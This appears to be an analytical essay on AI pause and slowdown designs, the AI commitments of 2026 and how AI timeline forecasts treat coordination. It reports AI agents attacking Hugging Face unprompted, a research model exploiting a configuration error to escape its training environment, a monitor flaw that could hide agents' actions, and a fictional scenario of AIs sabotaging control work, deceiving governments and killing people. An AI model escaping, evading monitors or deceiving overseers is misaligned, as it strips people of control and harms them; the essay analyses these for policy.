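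Nobody knows how quickly that would happen under a limit. Researchers often need many chips to test a new method, so losing access to them might slow progress. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant guessed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. Another expected researchers to find a method that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. If the second participant is right, controlling data centres would delay superhuman AI by a few years at most.

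### Whether the policing has to keep growing

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objected in 2023 that a long pause would need ever more intrusive policing. In the example above, the police would at first look for projects with millions of chips. After ten years they would have to find projects with 1,700 chips, which would fit in one building, and after fifteen years projects with only seven. They would then need access to ordinary offices and universities in every country.

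The MIRI limits would have to fall as well. An H100 does roughly 10²² operations in a year of training, so the limit of 10²⁴ operations allows about 100 chips to run for a year. In the example, a run of that size could produce a dangerous model after less than 13 years, and a run small enough to need no approval could do so after 17. Scher and colleagues allow for changes to their limits, but each reduction would bring more people under supervision.

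One reply is that governments can stop chip production. *How to Catch a GPU* accepts that people could acquire a small number of chips outside the agreement more easily than a large number, but finds no number at which its approach fails completely. In the worst case, it proposes that governments close the few factories that make new chips. That would limit the number in circulation, but would also impose large costs on people who had nothing to do with AI training.

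Alexander answers a broader version of the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He recalls hearing about a Washington insider who kept proposing regulation that seemed ordinary to him, while people in the technology industry insisted that enforcing it would take a world dictatorship. Alexander has a point about the first years of *Plan A*, when the rules apply mostly to companies with thousands of expensive chips. But he also accepts that rivals could no longer rely on such a deal once a university's computers could train a dangerous model, which is one reason he wants to finish within a few decades. Barnett's objection is therefore fairly weak against a ten-year pact, though it is serious against a permanent ban.

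Governments could misuse the inspection system well before then. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that the equipment would give them physical access to nearly everything people ask AI systems. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run under a firm promise not to record users' conversations, compared with the billions in use by the 2030s. The scenario's author replied that *Plan A* would still work with much more private use, and that most of the alternatives would give companies and governments even more power to abuse. Even if both points are right, a government could still keep the inspection equipment and drop the privacy rules.

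### A threat to destroy the data centres

*Plan A* lets computing power grow about 200-fold in its first few years, which creates a second way to break out. A government could expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres instead of hidden chips.

Under one proposal, "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would build its own in Canada, within American reach. The chips would also stop working unless they regularly received a "continue" message from the rival country. A government that cheated would then lose most of what it had built since the deal. The hope is that either country could carry out the threat without killing anyone, which should make it more credible than a threat of war.

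Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains why so much depends on this threat. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times (5²) as fast as it would have been without the deal. In 2040, it would be about 600 times (5⁴) as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if it broke down in 2033 and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

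The other side would therefore have to detect a violation and respond within days, and later within hours. The violator might use that time to send its model weights elsewhere or to defend its data centres with troops.

Forethought worries most that if one country cheated, the other would decide not to retaliate. Suppose the United States cheats in 2040. China can destroy the American data centres, but it will lose its own too. Each country also keeps a reserve of chips, safe from attack, in proportion to the number it had before the deal. China has more than half as much computing power as the United States in 2040, but it would have only a tenth as much if both had only their reserves left. Retaliating would therefore damage China's economy and leave it further behind.

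Scott Barrett found the same difficulty in treaties, where punishing a cheat also hurts the punishers. Nuclear deterrence doesn't solve it. Governments refrain from nuclear attacks because they expect retaliation, and China would refrain from destroying American data centres for the same reason. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of two economies before anyone could check it.

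### If the limit ends suddenly

In *Executive summary*, an outline of their plan, Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer a slowdown to a full pause, partly because they expect a pause to collapse within years or decades. The AI race would then resume, perhaps between governments that had become more hostile. A longer pause would also give hidden projects more time. If a pact has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 36% chance of lasting fifty. So they want to use the time gained by a slowdown to have expert-level AI work on the safety of more powerful AI.

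The argument depends on this work succeeding before the deal fails. If it doesn't, *Plan A* leaves far more computing power in place than a complete halt would. It also leaves a public list of methods that governments had judged too dangerous to use, and anyone who cheated could apply them immediately.

The harm from a faster restart depends on how dangerous the race already was. As Forethought points out, someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone loses little if it happens a hundred times faster. But someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of chips would have kept AI progress gradual, could consider the failed deal much worse than no deal.

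The hardwired pause should do better in this respect, because governments retire the chips that could restart the race. But people could still find better algorithms after production of those chips stopped. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a country that resumed training after ten years could get about 59,000 times as much from the same hardware. To prevent this, the professors' proposal would need something like MIRI's research limits, which would be the hardest for inspectors to enforce.

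Forethought leans towards freezing the supply of chips first and letting software improve slowly. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because governments could build more data centres later but would be very reluctant to destroy thousands they had already built. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Bigger models may also be safer than cleverly designed small ones, because people can more easily read the bigger models' written reasoning. Forethought is unsure which approach is better overall, and a member of the *Plan A* team said that a complete shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

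### Who changes the limits

All three designs would need frequent revision, because a limit that is safe in one year may be too high in the next. *Plan A* has a ceiling on AI capability that the two governments raise together. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works, and American experts want to ban the method. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China gives in.

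*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is not a decision procedure. Countries usually sign agreements to settle in advance how they will handle disputes, and few would give a rival the power to cripple their economy without knowing what steps would come first. One of the proposal's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. He thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle each dispute as it arose, and he invited critics to propose something better.

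Scher and colleagues propose an executive council to govern the agreement, at first made up of only the United States and China, and a technical body to coordinate the restrictions. The two countries could act quickly when they agreed, but no one could break a tie. The hardwired pause would require fewer decisions about training, but someone would have to choose which models to build into the chips. The companies that owned those models could become monopolists unless governments regulated them.

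The United States and Russia had to extend New START, their nuclear arms treaty, only once in fifteen years. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell threefold a year, members of an AI pact would have to cut their computing limit by two-thirds every year to keep the same margin of safety. If they deadlocked for two years, the limit would be nine times too high.

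## What companies and governments have agreed on AI so far

No government has adopted any of these three designs. The commitments companies and governments made in 2026 were much more modest, and nearly all were voluntary. They get vaguer roughly in order from single companies to groups of companies to rival governments. A company can stop its own work whenever it likes, but several companies have to trust each other and may need legal permission to act together, and rival governments have no law above them.

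### One company acting alone

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company could therefore continue development when the race is close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' race model predicts the least safety.

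OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, paused some of its training twice between July and October. In July, AI agents it was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without being asked to. In early August, OpenAI found signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in its own risk policy.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the attack. OpenAI immediately stopped its leading models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then allowed these uses again case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and whatever behaviour scores well is strengthened. OpenAI's largest planned training run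 stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026). The new monitoring needs extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to escape its closed training environment and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out, and they found ways to reach the live internet. The company says it fixed the flaws, and that the agents found no easy route that would also have hidden their activity from its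 monitors.

Outsiders could check only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

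Anthropic, which had similar though less severe incidents, also held back some work. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

So companies can stop valuable work at short notice without waiting for their rivals, which the simplest prisoner's dilemma would not predict. Katja Grace's explanation fits well, because a model that breaks into other organisations is bad for its owner too. But OpenAI's two training pauses lasted only 25 days in total, and the company itself decided when to end each one. Nobody knows whether it would have waited six months while a competitor overtook it. Holding back a finished product is probably a harder test, and in November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had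 held back to meet its safety standards.

### Several companies together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to slow down together. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about deception or cyberattacks from models too weak to carry out either. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of badly behaved agents could do. He worries that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

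His plan would slow AI progress without halting it, and has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
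- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that Amodei was right, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Musk's post didn't commit xAI to anything. Amodei's essay also links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Such a letter can show people in rival companies that others share their worry, which can help in a stag hunt, but it doesn't oblige any company to act.

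The second step requires several companies to act together, which might break the law. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they supply. It protects customers by keeping companies in a prisoner's dilemma, since firms that could rely on each other to hold back could also raise prices. A joint limit on AI progress could look like a cartel even if every company signed it out of fear of disaster. A government could solve this by granting an exemption or by imposing the limit itself.

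The plan also has a problem with time. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without costing the United States its lead. Suppose American companies are L months ahead of Chinese ones and slow to a fraction r of their previous speed, while the Chinese companies carry on as before. After t months, the slowdown has delayed the American companies by

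(1 − r)t months,

and the Chinese companies draw level when this delay equals L. If L is six months, roughly what Scher and colleagues' estimate implies, American companies at half speed lose their lead after a year. If they stop completely, they lose it after six months. Either way, the delay is six months. A delay of one or two years would therefore need a larger lead or China's cooperation, unless Chinese companies depend so much on American research that they would slow down too.

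On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has more members than the pledge on embedded evaluators, but none of these provisions limits how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that ignored them would face no legal penalty. This fits Scott Barrett's warning that it is easy to get everyone to join a treaty that requires very little.

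### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to the White House (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general.

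US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the US-China dialogue on AI in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two governments to share good methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. He also said that both should "harbor no illusions" about their differences (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

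Six days after the speech, the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a way of notifying each other of serious incidents, but that it was still unclear what this would cover or how it would work. This agreement is weaker than what the White House had announced in September.

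Even a modest channel between the two governments could be useful. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick and credible message might stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. Both governments would want that message to get through, so this is closer to pure coordination than to a prisoner's dilemma. Success would therefore be weak evidence that they could keep a limit that each was tempted to break.

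The Shenzhen meeting also produced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Bessent announced it on television the next day and called it one of the trip's main achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless someone clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. An officer who approves every recommendation within two seconds would still count as involved, and a foreign government would have great difficulty finding out how long the officer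 spent on each decision.

The APEC leaders adopted documents on trade, connectivity and innovation, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), a report by Russian state media. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also held a three-way meeting, nine months after New START had expired. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and pledged to discuss reducing nuclear risks.

The Trump administration has been fairly open about why it rejects an AI slowdown. Trump opposes any global regulation that would "control or stifle" AI, which he considers almost entirely good, though he says people have to watch it carefully. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November Bessent said that keeping American companies ahead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks.

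Beijing has been less direct. It called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Chinese state media reported that in Shenzhen, Xi asked for more coordination against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither statement gives a reason for or against slowing down. One possible reason against it is that China is behind. Bessent thinks it is probably many years behind in chips, and a slowdown that left American chip controls in place could preserve that gap. *Plan A* at least offers China an enforced tie. Amodei's plan is meant to keep the American lead, so Beijing has much less to gain from it.

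These arrangements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, but Trump's term ends in January 2029. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already saw the new chip rules, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the relationship. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can handle disputes without the presidents. New leaders could also want more restraint on AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

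### How much a few months can tell

By the end of November, the commitments made in September were less than three months old. Suppose an observer thinks a new commitment is equally likely to be durable, with a 0.35% chance of ending each year, or fragile, with a 50% chance of ending each year. A fragile commitment has an 84% chance of lasting three months, so if a new commitment lasts that long, her confidence that it is durable should rise only from 50% to 54%. If it lasts two years, her confidence should be about 80%.

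An early failure is more informative. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than three years. If its risk of failure had been 0.35% a year, the chance of it failing so soon would have been only about 1%. This is good evidence that the promise was fragile, but much weaker evidence about a treaty with inspectors and penalties, because no other party had agreed to the promise or could punish Anthropic for dropping it.

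The events of 2026 can show what companies and governments were willing to accept soon after a frightening incident. Nobody has yet agreed to a costly limit, so these events are no test of whether anyone will keep one for decades. The ratings below are rough judgements of how far each commitment had progressed on the four tasks by the end of November.

| Commitment | Agreeing | Verifying | Enforcing | Renewing |
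|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause (2023) | Easy: one company | Weak: largely the company's own judgement | None from outside | Failed: dropped in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Easy: one company | Partial: outsiders found flaws but had not verified the repairs | By the company itself | Not intended to last |
| Embedded evaluators | Partial: Anthropic, then OpenAI | Promising but new | Weak: no law requires it | Untested |
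| Joint limits on the speed of progress | Not agreed, and legally difficult | None | None | None |
| White House accord | Good: six companies | Outside auditors, untested | No legal force | Untested |
| US–China incident channel | In principle only | Unclear | None announced | Depends on two leaders |
| Human involvement in military AI decisions | Spoken, with no written text | None announced | None announced | Depends on two leaders |

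## How forecasts of advanced AI treat coordination

Nobody knows whether the commitments of 2026 will lead to a lasting limit on AI, but anyone who forecasts when advanced AI will arrive has to assume something about it. Forecasters do this in five ways: they assume that nobody slows AI down, multiply their estimate by the chance that nothing derails progress, write one scenario with restraint and one without, give a single estimate that covers every possibility, or forecast an agreement directly.

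### Assuming slowdowns away

For its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The median answer was 2047. When it asked about whole occupations instead of tasks, the median was 2116. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites both dates as evidence that experts are far from a consensus. It adds that answers varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year by which it would reach a given probability.

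It is also unclear whether a treaty would count as a "major negative disruption", as a nuclear war would. A researcher who would welcome a ban on large training runs might not call it negative. Some respondents may have allowed for a slowdown in their forecasts while others assumed there would be none, in which case the 2047 estimate combines forecasts made under different assumptions.

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when AI would become superhuman at coding, assuming no large-scale catastrophes, "no government or self-imposed slowdown", and no significant supply chain disruptions. The forecast therefore excludes slowdowns caused by a treaty or by a company's own decision to pause. In August 2026 the project described its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible".

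The group's model starts from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. It extends the trend in these measurements, then adjusts it for the help AI gives AI researchers and for limits on chips, investment and energy. The model therefore accounts for slowdowns caused by a shortage of chips, but not for those caused by a decision to use fewer chips.

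At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for AI able to replace a company's entire coding staff was mid-2032. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

In November METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, according to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI Futures team then forecast that AI able to take over AI research entirely would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes this forecast and a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

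This wording is looser than the 2025 version. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, which is probably not "substantial", but people could disagree about whether a six-month pause by one company would count. The assumption also appears beside only one of the two forecasts, so it is unclear whether the 35–65% depends on it.

A forecast of this kind is useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, because it describes what would happen otherwise. Someone choosing a career needs the overall chance that the technology will arrive, taking into account that people may slow it down, so the forecast is much less useful to them.

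### Multiplying by the chance of no derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, do put politics into the calculation. They entered a contest whose organisers defined AGI as AI that people can train quickly and cheaply to do almost any task of economic or strategic value, for about what a human worker costs or less. They took this to mean AI already deployed at scale and costing less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker. The contest's judges gave AGI a chance of roughly 10% to 45% by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders arrived at 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

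| Technical step | Probability | Derailment avoided | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI | 60% | Human regulation | 70% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | Delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | War | 70% |
| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | Pandemics | 90% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | Severe depressions | 95% |
| **All five** | **1.1%** | **All five** | **38%** |

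They rate the chance of regulation as high because they expect the approach of AGI to make people fear for their jobs and governments fear for their security. "Delay caused by AI itself" includes the possibility that a very intelligent but expensive AI advises people to slow down. Their main example of war is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which could cut off most of the world's AI chips. They assume that a depression happens once every 200 years, which gives about a 10% chance of one in twenty years, and that it would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043.

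The paper's estimate is low mainly because of the technical steps, not politics. Removing all five derailments raises it only from 0.4% to 1.1%. But if a forecaster gave the technical steps a joint probability of 60%, the same derailments would lower the forecast to 23%, so they matter much more to someone who expects the engineering to succeed.

Critics said the paper required too many things to go right at once. One compared the problem to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average. If each quantity has a symmetric bell-shaped distribution, that chance is 50%. Requiring all five to be above their own averages gives 1/2⁵, or about 3%, because it ignores cases in which a high value makes up for a low one. Advances in AI could likewise compensate for each other. For example, very efficient software needs fewer chips.

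Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, so their estimates already account for progress on one step making the next more likely. This doesn't answer the critic's objection, because the five quantities in the critic's example are independent, so the conditional probabilities are still 50% each and their product is still 3%. The paper's 16% estimate for running costs does account for software and hardware making up for each other, but the paper doesn't extend this to the whole list.

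Another critic pointed out that the paper includes events that could prevent AGI by 2043 but none that could make it more likely. He suggested an international race, an economic boom, and an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each had a 5% chance of producing AGI by 2043 when it would not otherwise have arrived, the paper's estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it would be about 3%. A co-author accepted that counting such events would give much higher numbers and called doing so "very reasonable".

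War and an AI race can both result from a failure to cooperate, but war would probably delay AGI and a race would probably bring it forward. The paper includes only war, which makes failed coordination look like a reason to expect AGI later.

### Telling the story twice

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, in April 2025. In it, AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. China steals the leading American company's model and is then only a few months behind. Once AI has taken over much of the research, the company's staff see signs that its AI systems are sabotaging work meant to keep those systems under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

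In one ending they continue the race. The AI systems train successors that share their own goals, and people give them more and more responsibility because they fear the other country will do so first. In 2028 the United States and China agree to run only a jointly designed AI, but both countries' systems have been deceiving them. In 2030 the AI uses a biological weapon to kill almost everyone.

In the other ending, the American company slows down and switches to a safer method. It has only a few months to test whether the method works, and luckily it does. The United States and China again make a deal, though this time only China's AI is working against its owners.

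Both endings contain an agreement between the two powers. In the race ending it comes too late to help, because the governments have left the details to systems that neither of them controls. The effect of an agreement here depends on when the governments make it and what they can still verify, whereas many forecasts treat an agreement as something that either happens or doesn't.

Eli Lifland and his co-authors thought the race ending of *AI 2027* was more likely than the slowdown ending. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says they wrote the slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like, and partly so that readers wouldn't think they were certain of disaster. They also tried to write an ending in which people had much longer than a few months to make AI safe, but struggled to find political assumptions for it that seemed realistic. This is some evidence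 that a long slowdown is hard to bring about, but the difficulty may also reflect what three or four forecasters in 2024 and 2025 could imagine. They later described such a slowdown in *Plan A*.

Lifland also mentions a problem with choosing the most likely event at each point in a story. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who picks the likelier outcome for each month will never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. A scenario could therefore omit a surprise treaty or a sudden war that its author considers quite likely in the long run.

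### Putting everything into one number

Forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting competition website, predict when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Among other tests, the system would have to assemble a model car and pass as human in a two-hour conversation with expert judges. The median date was October 2032 in Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026. According to a reader's comment on an AI Futures Project post, Metaculus's AGI median was February 2033 in early September.

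These dates should already reflect the chance of a pause, because the question doesn't tell forecasters to assume there won't be one. But it requires a public announcement, so a secret system built in violation of a treaty wouldn't count. Forecasters also have little reason to allow for worlds in which a catastrophe shuts down Metaculus, because their answers would never be scored.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters. It asks panellists how likely it is that most of them will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they will agree if they do. The institute defines AGI as AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' median probability was 80% and their median year was 2050. Superforecasters,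 people with an unusually good forecasting record, had a median year of 2047.

The experts' forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Their 50% chance by that date applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which they consider 80% likely, so the overall chance is closer to 0.8 × 50%. This is approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the panellists' own products. The 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive before 2100 would include a permanent ban, along with wars, collapses and the possibility that AGI is very difficult. The figures don't show how much of the 20% belongs to each.

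In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, including a one in ten chance of one caused by AI, and explains some of his reasoning. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether by extinction or in some other permanent way.

Ord says his estimate allows for a serious response to these dangers as they grow. It would have been substantially higher if he had assumed that effort would stay at about today's level. He compares this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he expects humanity to remove before pulling the trigger. The comparison implies a risk of about one in three without the extra effort.

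Several beliefs about cooperation would fit these figures. Ord might be sure that people will respond moderately and halve the risk, from one in three to one in six. Or he might see a 60% chance of a very strong response that cuts the risk to one in eighteen, and a 40% chance of no response at all. Both give an overall risk of one in six, but whether people respond matters far more in the second case. The overall figure is enough for placing a bet, but it is a poor guide to how much an agreement would help.

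### Forecasting the agreement itself

*Plan A* gives a 5–20% chance that its US–China deal, or something like it, will happen, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a July interview with Kokotajlo. If governments do adopt the plan, Kokotajlo still sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

The chance of a deal also depends on how much time is left to make one. In July, Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking over all AI research was the end of 2028, about two and a half years away. By November, his team expected that milestone in 2027. If a deal has an 8% chance of happening each year, it has a 19% chance of happening within two and a half years but only 8% within one. A shorter timeline therefore lowers the odds of an agreement unless it also frightens governments into acting faster.

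Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He argues that much Chinese progress builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, a slowdown needs less agreement at the start, and American companies would lose less of their lead than if Chinese companies kept their present speed.

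A forecasting question about AI coordination has to define what counts as an agreement or a pause. The answer to "Will the United States and China sign an AI agreement by the end of 2028?" could be yes because of a written arrangement for reporting AI accidents, even if it limited nothing. A question about whether a leading company will "pause" training needs to specify a minimum length for the pause, or OpenAI's 11-day stop would count.

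Forecasters also need to ask separately whether governments will sign an agreement and whether they will keep it. If governments have a 20% chance of signing a limit, and a signed limit has a 10% chance of lapsing each year, the chance that they sign it and keep it for three years is about 15%. A question about signing alone leaves out verification, enforcement and renewal, which largely determine whether the limit affects when advanced AI arrives.

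### How much an agreement moves the date

Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2035 if nobody slows it down. She thinks there is a 20% chance of an agreement that starts at the end of 2026, and a 5% chance of advanced AI by 2035 if that agreement holds. Her overall forecast is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 5% = 49%.

This assumes the agreement lasts all nine years. If instead it has a 10% chance of lapsing each year, its chance of lasting to the end of 2035 is 0.9⁹, or about 39%.

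What happens after a lapse matters too. One possibility is that work simply resumes at its old pace. To work this out, she can turn her 60% and 5% into constant yearly chances, which are about 10% without an agreement and 0.6% with one. Each agreement that lapses then leaves some number of years at the higher rate. Averaged over all the dates on which it might lapse, the chance of advanced AI by 2035 in worlds that sign the agreement is about 27%, so her overall forecast is

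0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 27% = 53%.

Developers might instead catch up completely, because chips and methods have kept improving in the meantime. The chance then returns to 60% after any lapse, the same as with no agreement, and her overall forecast rises to 56%.

| Chance of an agreement | Agreement holds | Lapses at 10% a year; work resumes at its old pace | Lapses at 10% a year; developers catch up |
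|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 43% | 49% |
| 80% | 16% | 33% | 43% |

The lapse rate hardly matters to a forecast unless the forecaster thinks governments will probably sign, in which case it matters more than almost anything else. In the bottom row, ignoring the chance that agreements fail cuts the forecast by half or more.

The 60% assumes that no war or depression slows AI down either. A real agreement might start years later than 2026. The agreement might also only halve the speed of progress, which would give a figure well above 5%.

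### What the headlines compare

In January 2026 the press reported that Kokotajlo now expected advanced AI later than he had first forecast. The original scenario had AI coding autonomously in 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. The revised forecast put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article based on one in *The Guardian*.

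Part of this change came from comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with medians in the new ones. For events that might take a very long time, the most likely year usually comes before the median. According to Lifland, 2027 was close to the year the authors thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's median was already somewhat later when the scenario came out. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to the press in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, explaining that they had never been confident AGI would arrive in 2027.

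The group did also revise its model's median date for full coding automation, which became about three to five years later, mostly because the team had improved the model and to a lesser extent because of new evidence. The team had not become more hopeful about an international agreement, although the phrase "breathing space for humanity" could give that impression.

On 10 November the group published an update called *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, according to a list of AI Futures Project posts. The title leaves out the assumption of no substantial slowdown, even though the post calls for a pause. Someone who saw only the headlines could think the forecast had moved from 2027 to 2034 and back, and not realize that a government's decision could change it.

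Setting several forecasts side by side shows how little their dates have in common:

| Forecast | What it dates | What it assumes about restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2023) | Machines better and cheaper at every task | No "major negative disruption" to science | 2047 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) | AI doing nearly all valuable work for under $25 an hour | 37% chance that regulation or AI-caused delay derails it | 0.4% by 2043 |
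| LEAP experts (2026) | AGI that most panellists recognise | None, but the date applies only if AGI comes before 2100 | 2050 |
| *Plan A* (2026) | Superintelligence | A US–China deal holds | 2040 |
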